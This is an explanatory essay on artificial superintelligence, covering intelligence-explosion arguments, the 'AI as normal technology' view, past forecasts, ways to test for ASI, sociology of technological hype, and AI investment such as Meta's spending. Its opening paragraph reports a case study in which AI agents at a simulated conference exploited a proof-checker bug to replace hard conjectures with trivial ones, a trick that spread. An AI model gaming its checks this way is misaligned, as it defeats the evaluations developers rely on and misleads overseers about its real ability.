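Developers also need to know whether each new version is better than the last, which is difficult when no human can do the task well enough to mark it. In a 2026 case study that Genewein and colleagues describe, AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some agents reported the cheating and organised a boycott, but had no power to stop it. A company that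 trained its models against a faulty test like this could make them better at cheating rather than at mathematics.

The last obstacle is a deliberate slowdown after an accident or a public backlash. Competition between companies and countries pushes the other way.

### Thorstad and the intelligence explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) challenges a stronger claim than the existence of ASI. He is willing to assume that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that it will then improve itself faster and faster until it is hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people.

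The dispute depends on the kind of growth. In exponential growth, each doubling takes the same time, so a quantity that doubles every two years takes 20 years to grow a thousandfold. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next six, the next three and so on, the doubling times add up to 24 months, and the quantity becomes infinite at that point. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

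Real quantities can grow like this for a while but then slow down. Thorstad gives the example of a 1960 model that extended the trend in world population and projected an infinite population in 2026. Growth has since slowed, and the population is now a little over eight billion.

He has several reasons to expect AI to slow down too:

- **Ideas get harder to find.** US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive, and chips kept improving only because companies put far more people and money into it.
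- **One slow step can hold up the rest.** If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth stays the same, the whole process is only ten times faster.
- **Physics sets limits.** The smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- **More computing brings modest gains.** In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing has produced roughly linear improvement.

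He adds that such an extraordinary claim needs unusually strong evidence, which its defenders haven't supplied. Chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

#### Replies to Thorstad

A company could add AI researchers much faster than a university can train human ones. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute grew tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after little more than a year. Part of that growth comes from spending more money. With their figures for hardware and algorithms alone, the increase would take about two years. That is still very fast compared with the 43 years over which chip research became 18 times harder, but AI researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish, as human researchers do.

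The objection about slow steps also weakens if AI takes over those steps. Automating all but a tenth of the work can make the process at most ten times faster, and automating all but a hundredth raises that limit to a hundred times. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modeled the economics of this kind of feedback. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks didn't change the result as long as automation spread quickly enough. The result depends on a level of automation that has not been reached, since people still direct AI research at the leading companies.

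In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) reply to sceptics such as Thorstad by separating a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety, and they model mathematically when strong growth would occur.

Such models depend on r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. If AI does the research, more efficient software also means more research, so growth speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. A reader who checked the paper's figures pointed out an error in one estimate of r, whose 90% range should be 0.82 to 2.42. Because that range includes values on both sides of 1, growth could either speed up or slow down under this estimate.

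The same reader doubted that a thousand copies of one AI would be worth a thousand researchers, because the copies would share the same blind spots. One author replied with the example of Ava, an imaginary engineer. A company that keeps hiring eventually has to accept weaker candidates, but every copy of Ava is as good as the first and can learn a new specialism. Both points are reasonable, and copies would probably be more useful for running many separate experiments than for questioning an assumption they all share.

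*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* supports Thorstad on the most extreme version, in which growth becomes infinite in a finite time. It shows that this can happen only if each trip around the feedback loop takes less time than the last, with the time rapidly approaching zero. If developers always need at least a week to train and check a new model, there can be no true singularity, although AI could still improve faster than exponentially.

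Thorstad makes a good case that nobody should take an intelligence explosion for granted, but ASI requires much less than an explosion. Chess programs' ratings rose roughly linearly as computers improved, and that was enough to take them far past the world champion. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 800 points higher than an opponent can expect to score about 99% of the maximum. If AI improved that steadily in nearly every field, ASI could arrive gradually even if Thorstad were right about everything.

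### AI as normal technology

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating superintelligence as the likely next stage. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and predicts that it will change a great deal, but over decades. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that people feel the benefits and harms of AI when they use it, not when a laboratory develops it. Hospitals, courts and airlines take a long time to change how they work, and a more capable model doesn't remove those delays.

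This is mainly an argument about effects. A machine in a laboratory could outperform every expert while hospitals spent twenty years deciding how to use it, and it would still be an ASI by Bostrom's definition. But the two also doubt that anyone could build such a machine quickly. In 2025 they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with authors who expect superintelligence. In it, they argue that AI as capable as the best humans would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit how fast it could be developed. The two regard the idea of superintelligence as incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

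Narayanan and Kapoor's view is hard to test with new models. They write that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it, because they expect AI's effects to be slow however its abilities change. But some of their claims could prove false. They accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if "strong AGI", meaning AI at least as good as top humans at virtually everything, is developed and in use within a decade. They also expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, which would rule out ASI before 2075.

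They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that enormous amounts of calculation help in chess but not in forecasting, so good teams may already be close to the best possible result.

Scott Alexander, a writer who worked on the rival scenario *AI 2027*, replied that humans evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded exact forecasts, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes from tools and training as well as biology, and improves when the tools and training do. Alexander is right that biology gives no reason to expect a limit near human level, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about trained people with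 tools. A forecasting contest between teams of such people and an AI would test that prediction better than further argument about evolution.

Other critics object to the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. That is fair, since a machine that could eventually do nearly all mental work would be unusual however slowly it spread. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* cites an interview in which Narayanan describes company bosses handing most of their big decisions to AI. To that critic, such systems already sound close to human thinking. If so, part of the disagreement is about terminology rather than what will happen.

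### Forecasts and how they have done

Several forecasts in the history of the subject have now fallen due, at least in part:

| Forecast | What it predicted | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, within the twentieth century | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Right that it would not come before 2005; otherwise open |
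| Bostrom, 1998 | Computers reach the lower estimate of the brain's speed between 2004 and 2008 | Right, in 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Neuroscientists discover the brain's basic principles in about 15 years | Wrong |
| Son, 2024 | ASI within ten years | Open until 2034 |

The forecast about hardware did well, while the forecasts about minds did badly or remain open. Good's prediction failed only weakly, because he said "more probably than not", which allows a substantial chance of being wrong. Social effects are also hard to forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor credit Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, with an "eerily accurate" 2021 account of how the technology would develop up to 2026, but say his predictions about society were mostly wrong.

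Forecasters of strong AGI have also moved their dates later. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date was 2028, and two co-authors, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, both had medians of 2031. Later that year, Asterisk gave the dates as 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. These aren't forecasts of ASI, since a system that only equalled the best humans at everything wouldn't have the large lead that Bostrom requires.

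Both camps underestimated AI's ability to discover new science independently. The joint article predicted that AI would still lack this ability in early 2029. The minimum-spanning-tree algorithm of November 2026, whose main ideas came entirely from AI, makes that prediction look wrong, if theoretical computer science counts as science.

Two forecasts from 2026 give dates for changes in how AI research will work, though they are easy to mistake for forecasts of ASI. In February, FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), from an American think tank, predicted that within a year or two automated workers would increase the effective workforce of each leading laboratory from thousands to hundreds of thousands. In May, The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to May 5, 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028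 at 60%. An AI could improve its successors without ever becoming far better than people at other work, such as running a hospital.

Lord Leong's answer in Parliament that February included a date, 2030, but was too vague to count as a forecast of ASI either. Genewein and colleagues explain that when growth is exponential or faster, small disagreements about its rate produce such a wide range of possible dates that the median date may be of little use to anyone making a decision.

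A forecast like Clark's also can't be just right or wrong, because 60% leaves a 40% chance that the event doesn't happen. One way to score it is to square the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Clark would score (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if it happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't, while someone who said 50% would score 0.25 either way. A single result proves little, but a forecaster who averages above 0.25 over many questions would have done better to say 50% every time.

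People first have to agree on what counts as a system improving itself. A sceptic in Der Spiegel (2026) argued that a system that truly did so would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would plan the rest alone. Today people still choose which part of the code to improve, and they check the results because AI is not yet good enough at judging its own work. In 2028, someone with a looser definition could say that Clark was right while this sceptic disagreed, even if both had the same facts.

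### What would confirm it

Finding an ASI would be harder than finding Neptune, because no single observation would be enough. Genewein and colleagues argue that people who were handed an ASI wouldn't recognise it if they gave it only mundane tasks. An ASI used only to write polite emails would look much like existing models.

Their own definition, which compares the machine with a huge group of experts, is also too expensive to test directly. A single comparison with 20,000 experts working for ten years at $100,000 a year each would cost $20 billion. Testers could instead use problems that whole fields have failed to solve, but that would favour subjects like mathematics, where people can check an answer once they have it.

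Hassabis has suggested testing an AI's creativity by seeing whether it could come up with general relativity using only the information available to Einstein. The developers would have to remove all later information from its training data. The remaining data would include decades of reports about Vulcan, and the AI would have to explain Mercury's orbit without that planet. In 2025 he said that no AI could pass. Success would be strong evidence against the abstraction barrier, but the evidence would come from only one field.

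Strong evidence of ASI would have to cover many fields at once. Independent testers could publish a long list of tasks in advance, from planning surgery to settling disputes, then draw some at random and compare the AI with the best human teams. A system that could win on only 95% of the list would have about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of winning 60 randomly chosen tasks in a row. A perfect result on 60 tasks would therefore be good evidence that the system could win on at least 95% of the full list.

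The testers would have to keep the chosen tasks secret until the test, so that nobody could train the system on them. They would also have to check how it won, in case it had found a fault in the test, as the agents at the simulated conference did, and require large wins, because narrow ones across the whole list would meet Google DeepMind's 2023 definition but not Bostrom's. Even then, people would disagree about borderline results. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the idea of AGI is so imprecise that people may not know, even afterwards, whether someone has built it, and ASI has the same problem in those borderline cases.

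Outsiders can run such a test only on systems they can access, and laboratories hold stronger models that they haven't released. A laboratory could have a system whose full ability nobody has measured, just as astronomers recorded Neptune many times before 1846 without realising it was a planet. It could also measure that ability and keep the result private.

There is some evidence against a hidden ASI. METR found that people still controlled Anthropic's internal research, which would be odd if the company had a machine far better than all of them. A company with an ASI would also probably make discoveries in many fields at once. But METR investigated only one company for a limited time, and a company could keep its discoveries secret.

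In the Asterisk article, people who disagree about nearly everything beyond the next few years agree that a secret burst of rapid progress would be dangerous. They recommend independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. Audits of internal models would also help to establish whether an ASI already exists, because outsiders can now say with much more confidence that no released model is an ASI than that no laboratory has one.

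## What talk of superintelligence does now

People can act on the expectation of ASI whether or not any laboratory has built it. Sociologists have studied such expectations about other technologies since at least the early 1990s, and their work explains how people can commit money and effort to a forecast before anyone knows whether it is right. Critics accuse AI companies of using forecasts of ASI to gain power, sell products and draw attention away from harms that AI already causes.

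### From a promise to a requirement

Harro van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that people convert promises about a technology into requirements. He returned to the idea in a later chapter, *Forceful Futures* (2000). The process runs roughly as follows:

1. **Promise.** Someone says that a technology could do something valuable.
2. **Agenda.** A company or government puts it on a list of things to work on, and gives a team money and time.
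3. **Requirement.** The team now has to deliver, because it accepted the money. Rivals see the team at work and feel bound to start their own.

By the third step, people can take part without believing the promise. Suppose a company thinks a technology has only a 20% chance of working. Joining the race costs $10 million, but staying out will cost $100 million in lost business if a rival succeeds. The expected loss from staying out is 20% of $100 million, or $20 million, so the company joins even though it thinks the technology will probably fail. Its decision then makes the race look more serious to everyone else.

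One of van Lente's examples was the worldwide race for high-definition television. In 1986 Japan asked an international standards body to adopt its system. European governments and manufacturers feared losing the television market and began a rival project the same year, although nobody knew how much viewers would pay for a sharper picture. Europe gave up its system in 1993, and broadcasters eventually adopted digital systems instead. The requirement to compete was real even though the European system it produced never caught on.

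When sociologists call expectations performative, they mean that describing the future can be enough to make people invest, whether or not the promise is kept (Nerlich, 2017). Joly and Le Renard (2021) add that a promise can make a technology look necessary and align many different people's expectations.

Recent use of the word "superintelligence" fits this account fairly well, since Microsoft announced its superintelligence team a few months after Meta set one up. But the order of events doesn't prove that Meta's decision caused Microsoft's, and Microsoft had separate reasons connected with its OpenAI contract.

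### Acting without knowing

Companies usually try to estimate the return before they invest. The German sociologist Jens Beckert pointed out in his 2016 book *Imagined Futures* that this is often impossible, because nobody can calculate the odds of something that has never happened. People instead imagine a particular future and act as if it were going to happen. Beckert called these imagined futures "fictional expectations". Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) writes in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that they take the place of missing knowledge.

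An expectation is "fictional" here if people act on it before they can know whether it will come true. It may still turn out to be right. For example, a couple might buy a large house because they imagine having three children, and then have three.

Some expectations also help to make themselves true. The American sociologist Robert Merton named the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948 and illustrated it with a sound bank that is rumoured to be about to fail. Customers rush to withdraw their money, and because no bank keeps all its deposits in cash, it fails. By Merton's definition, the belief must be false at first and become true because people acted on it.

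He also described the opposite, a prediction that prevents itself. If forecasters warn that a motorway will be jammed on Friday, enough drivers may stay at home to keep it clear. A warning about ASI could work the same way if it led governments to stop the research, and the forecasters would then appear to have been wrong.

Belief can influence some outcomes more than others. It could ruin Merton's bank on its own, because a bank survives only while customers trust it, but it could not have put the planet Vulcan inside Mercury's orbit. ASI lies somewhere between the two. Belief in ASI can attract researchers and money for chips, but it can't make a method work if the method has a fundamental limit.

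### How Moore's law kept an industry in step

Computer chips are also in between, and the best-known forecast that helped to fulfil itself was about them. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for at least ten years.

Mollick (2006) explains how Moore reached this figure. Processing a silicon wafer costs about the same however many components it holds, so packing more onto a chip makes each one cheaper. But as chips become more complex, more of them contain a defect and must be thrown away. In any given year, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Moore plotted five points for this number and extended the line to 65,000 components in 1975, which proved quite accurate.

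That year Moore revised the forecast. He expected a new kind of memory chip to use up most of the gains from clever design, after which the number of components would double only every two years. He thought the change would take about five years. But the new chip failed because natural background radiation disturbed it, and the slowdown came almost at once. He was right about the new rate but predicted too many components.

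Popular articles often give a third version of Moore's law, in which chips double in performance every 18 months. Over ten years, doubling every year gives a 1,024-fold increase, compared with about 100-fold for every 18 months and 32-fold for every two years. Mollick concludes that the law has seemed so accurate because people kept changing it to suit the industry.

Even so, it gave chipmakers a timetable. To make smaller components, a chipmaker needs other companies to have the right materials and machines ready at the same time. A lens maker won't spend years on a better lens unless it expects customers, and the chipmaker can't design the chip unless it expects the lens. If both expect the next generation of chips in two years, they can both start work.

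*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) describes how Moore and his closest associates deliberately encouraged this. They promoted Moore's law throughout the industry and set up national and international roadmaps to fix the direction and pace of development, because Intel depended on its suppliers to keep up. Moore also used the law to sell chips and beat competitors. With revisions, the forecast was also fairly accurate.

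It is harder to say how much of the progress Moore's law caused. Moore originally reasoned that denser chips were cheaper, and companies would have wanted cheaper chips without his forecast. Nobody can test how much slower the industry would have moved without it.

Progress toward ASI is harder to measure than progress under Moore's law, which matters for both coordination and honesty. Anyone could count the components on a new chip and compare the result with the forecast. Suppliers knew what they had to deliver and when, and Intel's customers could see if it fell behind. Forecasts of ASI have no agreed unit and usually no intermediate targets. They can persuade companies to build in the same general direction, but companies can't use them to check their progress.

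### Deep hype

Belsunces Gonçalves builds a theory around this difficulty. Ordinary hype is short-lived. A company announces a breakthrough, investors hurry in before the opportunity closes, and many are disappointed. He uses "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation in a future so distant and undefined that nobody can check them now. Investors can stay excited for much longer because there is never a date when the promise has clearly failed.

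Vagueness also helps supporters of a technology that might do almost anything, because they can move on to another use when the first disappoints. Belsunces Gonçalves contrasts such broad technologies with insulin, which has a narrow purpose. If insulin hadn't lowered blood sugar, its supporters would have had little else to offer.

His material consists of public statements and documents by leading figures in AGI, including blog posts, interviews, manifestos and company mission statements. He finds nine kinds of uncertainty in it. Four concern what AGI is, and the other five concern what it would do to the world. He writes about AGI, but most of them apply to ASI as well:

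| Uncertainty | What remains open about AGI | Does it apply to ASI? |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | What "general" means | Yes: definitions differ on the comparison group and the size of the lead |
| Application | What people would use it for | Yes: by definition it could do nearly anything |
| Temporal | When it will arrive | Yes, and more so if it comes after AGI |
| Value | How it would earn money | Partly: companies already sell AI, but nobody can price an ASI |
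| Governance | Who should control it, and how | Yes |
| Economic | What happens to jobs, prices and inequality | Yes |
| Geopolitical | Whether it would let one country dominate | Yes |
| Existential | Whether it would rescue or destroy humanity | Yes: many of these fears are about ASI in the first place |
| Ethical | Whether people have a duty to build it or to hold back | Yes |

Some of his evidence is already about superintelligence. In September 2024 Sam Altman wrote that it might be "a few thousand days" away. That could mean early 2030 (2,000 days) or mid-2038 (5,000 days), so a reader in 2031 couldn't say that Altman had been wrong.

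Other statements in the same paper are easier to check because they give a year. Shane Legg said in 2011 that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and Demis Hassabis said in 2025 that it would begin to happen in 2030. People will still need an agreed definition of AGI to judge the results. Deep hype describes the vaguest promises well, but some forecasts by AI executives are more specific.

Belsunces Gonçalves also describes AGI as perpetually just out of reach. This now looks wrong under less demanding definitions of AGI, since GPT-6 Astra arguably matches a median person on most short, well-defined cognitive tasks. His theory may now fit ASI better than AGI.

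The paper is theoretical, by its own description, and interprets what people said. It doesn't measure whether anyone invested, voted or chose a career because of these statements. An investor may have put money into OpenAI because of a distant promise or because millions of people were using ChatGPT, and we can't tell which from the statements alone. A researcher could test this by comparing companies with similar products and sales to see whether the ones that talk about AGI raise more money.

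The political part of the theory is even harder to test. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks the hype serves people who want little democratic control over technology. He includes both the investor Marc Andreessen, who says any delay to AI will cause deaths, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called for shutting AI development down, though he acknowledges that their positions are diverse. If enthusiasm and alarm both count as support for the same programme, it is hard to imagine a statement about AGI that would count against the theory.

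### The charge that prophecy is a strategy for power

In his December 2025 essay for Noema magazine, *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, University College Cork lecturer James O'Sullivan describes the prophecy of superintelligence as "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power".

In O'Sullivan's account, executives warn that AI could destroy humanity and so present themselves as the people who understand the danger. They then say they must build it before someone less careful does. If the public accepts this, the same few companies get large investments, light regulation and the right to make the decisions. He adds that forecasts of AGI in five to 20 years are convenient for these companies, because that is soon enough to justify spending now and late enough that nobody has to answer for the result.

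He also thinks repetition makes the outcome look inevitable. Investors pay for AGI because it seems near, researchers follow the money, and other kinds of AI lose staff and funds. The forecast attracts the resources that help make it come true. Van Lente described the same process. The critique adds an accusation, but the process can operate even if nobody intends it.

O'Sullivan's main illustration is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board dismissed Altman over concerns about his candour, Microsoft offered jobs to him and any staff who followed, and employees threatened to leave. Altman returned, and the board members who had opposed him resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that the crisis was about profit and never about saving humanity. The episode shows that the company's main funder and its staff had more power than the board. It is weak evidence of what the staff believed, because they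 may have trusted Altman, worried about their shares, or both.

He accepts that abstract work on superintelligence clarified questions about control and long-term risk, which later helped policymakers, and he doesn't argue that ASI is impossible. His question is who gets to decide what companies build. In his view, an executive who says that nobody can stop progress is hiding a decision that people made and could change. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that organisations may overstate how independent AI systems are and so obscure the human decisions behind them.

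#### Whether the motive matters

A speaker's motive doesn't settle whether a warning is true. Suppose a company that sells fire alarms tells a hotel manager that the hotel's wiring is dangerous. The company will profit if the manager believes it, which is a good reason to have an independent electrician check the wiring, but not a reason to conclude that it's safe.

Nobody can inspect an ASI, so people depend more on expert opinion, and the experts' interests affect how much weight their unsupported statements deserve. If an executive says that superintelligence is near and gives no evidence, a listener can reasonably discount the claim. The executive's motive matters much less when they publish results that others can check.

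Many of the people who warn about AI also have no AI company to promote. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that academics, politicians and members of civil society signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk alongside company executives. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google mainly so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

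O'Sullivan would answer that people can have interests other than shares. He describes how donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, paid for research centres and policy work on AI risk. Someone whose salary depends on such a centre has a reason to think the risk is serious. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI. By the same rule, readers should check the paper's arguments rather than dismiss them because of where he works.

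#### Whether it is marketing

Critics also charge that warnings about superintelligence serve as advertising, because saying a machine could end the world makes it sound very powerful. Belsunces Gonçalves quotes a description of AGI as "purely a marketing term".

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that fear is a good way to sell AI. Tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products because frightened voters demand regulation. The researchers also find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise in AI investment. They think ChatGPT probably caused both, by attracting investors and making people worry about what would come next.

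The comparison with tobacco is imperfect. Nobody buys cigarettes because they cause cancer, but an army might buy an AI system because it is powerful enough to be dangerous. Fear could therefore attract some customers as well as regulators. Swoboda and colleagues are right that nobody has shown which effect is larger. And as Moore's law shows, a forecast used to sell a product can also be accurate.

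### The charge that "superhuman" demeans people

In *The Danger of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (Noema, 2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor raises a different objection, to calling machines "superhuman" for performing tasks faster or more accurately than people. In her view, the word suggests that being human consists of performing tasks efficiently, which leaves out much of what people value in one another, such as caring for a friend or taking responsibility for a decision. She fears that people who accept this description will come to think less of themselves and become easier to treat as inefficient machines.

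This charge applies well to OpenAI's charter, which measures AGI by "economically valuable work". A parent who comforts a child at night isn't doing economically valuable work in the usual sense, so a machine could qualify as AGI without being able to comfort a child. The charge is weaker against Bostrom's definition, which includes wisdom and social skills.

One can also compare performance without comparing worth. A crane lifts more than any person, and builders don't feel diminished by it. Vallor could reply that few people ever thought lifting made them human, while many think intelligence does. Her essay is an argument rather than an experiment, but psychologists could measure whether the word actually lowers people's opinion of themselves. Her objection is about how people describe the machine, so it would still apply if someone built an ASI.

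### Does it distract from present harms?

The most common complaint is that people who worry about a future machine neglect the harm that AI does today. In a 2023 editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes, *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks now. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees warnings about future AI as a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI. Thorstad, the critic of the intelligence explosion, argues that companies use such warnings to look responsible while doing less about the damage they cause.

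O'Sullivan gives examples of that damage. Warehouse workers follow routes set by software that also monitors their breaks. Content moderators, many of them in poorer countries, spend their days looking at violence and abuse so that AI can learn to recognise it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* similarly complains that wealthy countries decide which risk counts as most important, while countries such as Kenya have already suffered online misinformation campaigns.

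But "distraction" can mean that the public worries less about present harms, that politicians pass fewer laws against them, or that funders move money away from them. Evidence about one of these doesn't settle the others.

#### What happened in the experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States, with 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that all the items would read similarly.

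Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. In two of the experiments they also rated how likely the harm was and how much it would matter. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about extinction should give immediate harms lower ratings.

On the whole, they didn't. Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first, it also raised their ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

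In the second experiment, however, reading about extinction lowered the rating of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. Even if all 69 were false, three or four would be expected to look true by chance at the usual 5% level. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of statistical significance. The third experiment, which had more participants, found no such drop.

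This is good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, that a few alarming headlines make people forget about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage. Participants also don't have to prioritize when rating harms. They can give both kinds nine out of ten, but a minister with one bill to introduce has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* likewise treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

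#### Laws and budgets

The evidence on policy consists mainly of examples, some of which both sides use. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, and Swoboda and colleagues cite it as proof that politicians were still dealing with present harms. O'Sullivan notes that the order placed its strictest duties on developers of very large models, and concludes that political attention had moved to the future. Both descriptions of the order are accurate. The two sides disagree about whether to judge an order by how many subjects it covers or by how strictly it regulates each one.

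Swoboda and colleagues have a stronger example from California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of his objections was that it overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised systems. In that case, concern about future risks didn't crowd out action on present ones. They also cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that funding for AI ethics organisations had continued and that public interest in the subject had held steady or grown.

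They call the distraction charge "largely unsupported", but accept that some displacement is possible. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data first, while someone worried about extinction might think that would achieve little. A developer with only one team would have to choose which concern to address first.

Suppose a regulator has 40 inspectors, all working on present harms. The government, alarmed about ASI, then pays for 20 more to work on future risks. The share working on present harms falls from 100% to 67%, but the number stays at 40. If the government had instead moved ten of the original 40 to future risks, a quarter of the work on present harms would have stopped. Researchers therefore need to know what happened to the number of inspectors and whether the extra money would have existed without the alarm, neither of which they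 can learn by counting speeches or headlines.

### What present effects are evidence of

Some people treat the scale of this activity as a sign that ASI must be coming, arguing that so many well-informed investors can't all be wrong. The strength of this evidence depends on what investors would have done if ASI were impossible.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that ASI is possible. They also think investors would be 90% likely to spend heavily if it is possible, and 60% likely to do so out of competition and hope if it isn't. Seeing heavy spending should raise their estimate to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. If they think heavy spending is equally likely either way, their estimate should stay at 50%. Van Lente's account suggests that the two likelihoods of heavy spending may be close, because companies join a race partly to avoid being left behind.

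Even the higher estimate is about whether ASI is possible, not whether it exists. If anything, most of the activity implies that the people involved don't think they have an ASI yet, as when a company asks investors for money to build one.

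## Superintelligence as a reason to invest and build

An investor who calls ASI real may mean only that the prospect of it already influences spending. This is true if companies have committed large sums, give superintelligence as a reason, and would spend less if they didn't expect it. The sums are easy to find, and executives have often explained them in public, but there is no record of what the companies would have spent if they had never expected ASI.

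### How small a chance can justify a project

An illustrative project shows why this is hard to work out. It costs 100 to build, and ordinary sales, such as advertising or cloud computing, will be worth 90 over its life. On those sales alone it loses 10. If ASI would add 1,000 to its value, the chance of ASI at which the project breaks even is:

(100 − 90) ÷ 1,000 = 1%

A manager will build whether they put the chance of ASI at 2% or 80%. If ordinary sales are worth 110 instead, even a manager who is certain that ASI is impossible will build. Outsiders see the same construction in all these cases, so they cannot tell from the spending how likely investors think ASI is.

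The size of the payoff matters as much as the chance of getting it. If ASI would add only 50, the break-even chance rises from 1% to 20%. Someone who expects an enormous payoff can therefore invest even if they think ASI will almost certainly never arrive.

Expecting ASI can affect how much a company builds, even when its ordinary business is profitable. Suppose it can build three data centres for 100 each. Ordinary sales will be worth 130 at the first, 95 at the second and 70 at the third, because the company serves its most profitable customers first. If it had no hope of ASI, it would build only the first.

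Suppose a data centre costs a company 100 to build, and without ASI a second would be worth 95 and a third 70. If ASI would add 1,000 to the value of each, a 1% chance of ASI adds 10. The second is then worth 105 and the third 80, so the company builds two. It would build the third only if it thought ASI was at least 3% likely. Someone who knew these costs and values could infer from the two data centres that the company puts the chance of ASI between 0.5% and 3%. Real companies don't publish such figures, and may not know them.

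### Meta builds early

In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's capital spending, which covers long-lived assets such as buildings and computers and includes its AI data centres, was $34.9 billion (Meta, 2026). That was $2.1 billion more than the $32.8 billion in cash its operations brought in.

Meta expected capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026. Its revenue for the first nine months was $181.7 billion, according to ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026), and it forecast another $73 billion to $76 billion for the last three. Capital spending would therefore equal 52% to 57% of the year's revenue. In 2025 the figure was about 37%, which Mint's *Meta still has a lot to prove in AI race* called the highest among the largest technology companies.

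Zuckerberg has said that superintelligence affects these plans. In October 2025 he told analysts that people disagree about when it will arrive, and that Meta should "aggressively front-load building capacity" to be ready for the most optimistic cases. He said that if it took longer, Meta would use the extra computing in its core business and, at worst, slow new building for a while, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Forecasts Bigger Capital Costs Next Year*.

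This is good evidence that Meta would spend less now without the expectation. It is weaker evidence about Meta's total spending over ten years, because "front-load" means building sooner, and the company might have wanted the same data centres eventually.

Zuckerberg's fallback plan plays the same role as the ordinary sales of 90 in the first example. The more Meta can recover through advertising, the less likely superintelligence has to be for the investment to be worthwhile. Mint reports that on the same call, Zuckerberg said the core business could profitably use much more computing than Meta had been able to give it, and that AI recommendations had increased the time people spent on Facebook by 5% in that quarter. If he was right about the core business, Meta may not have needed superintelligence to justify the spending.

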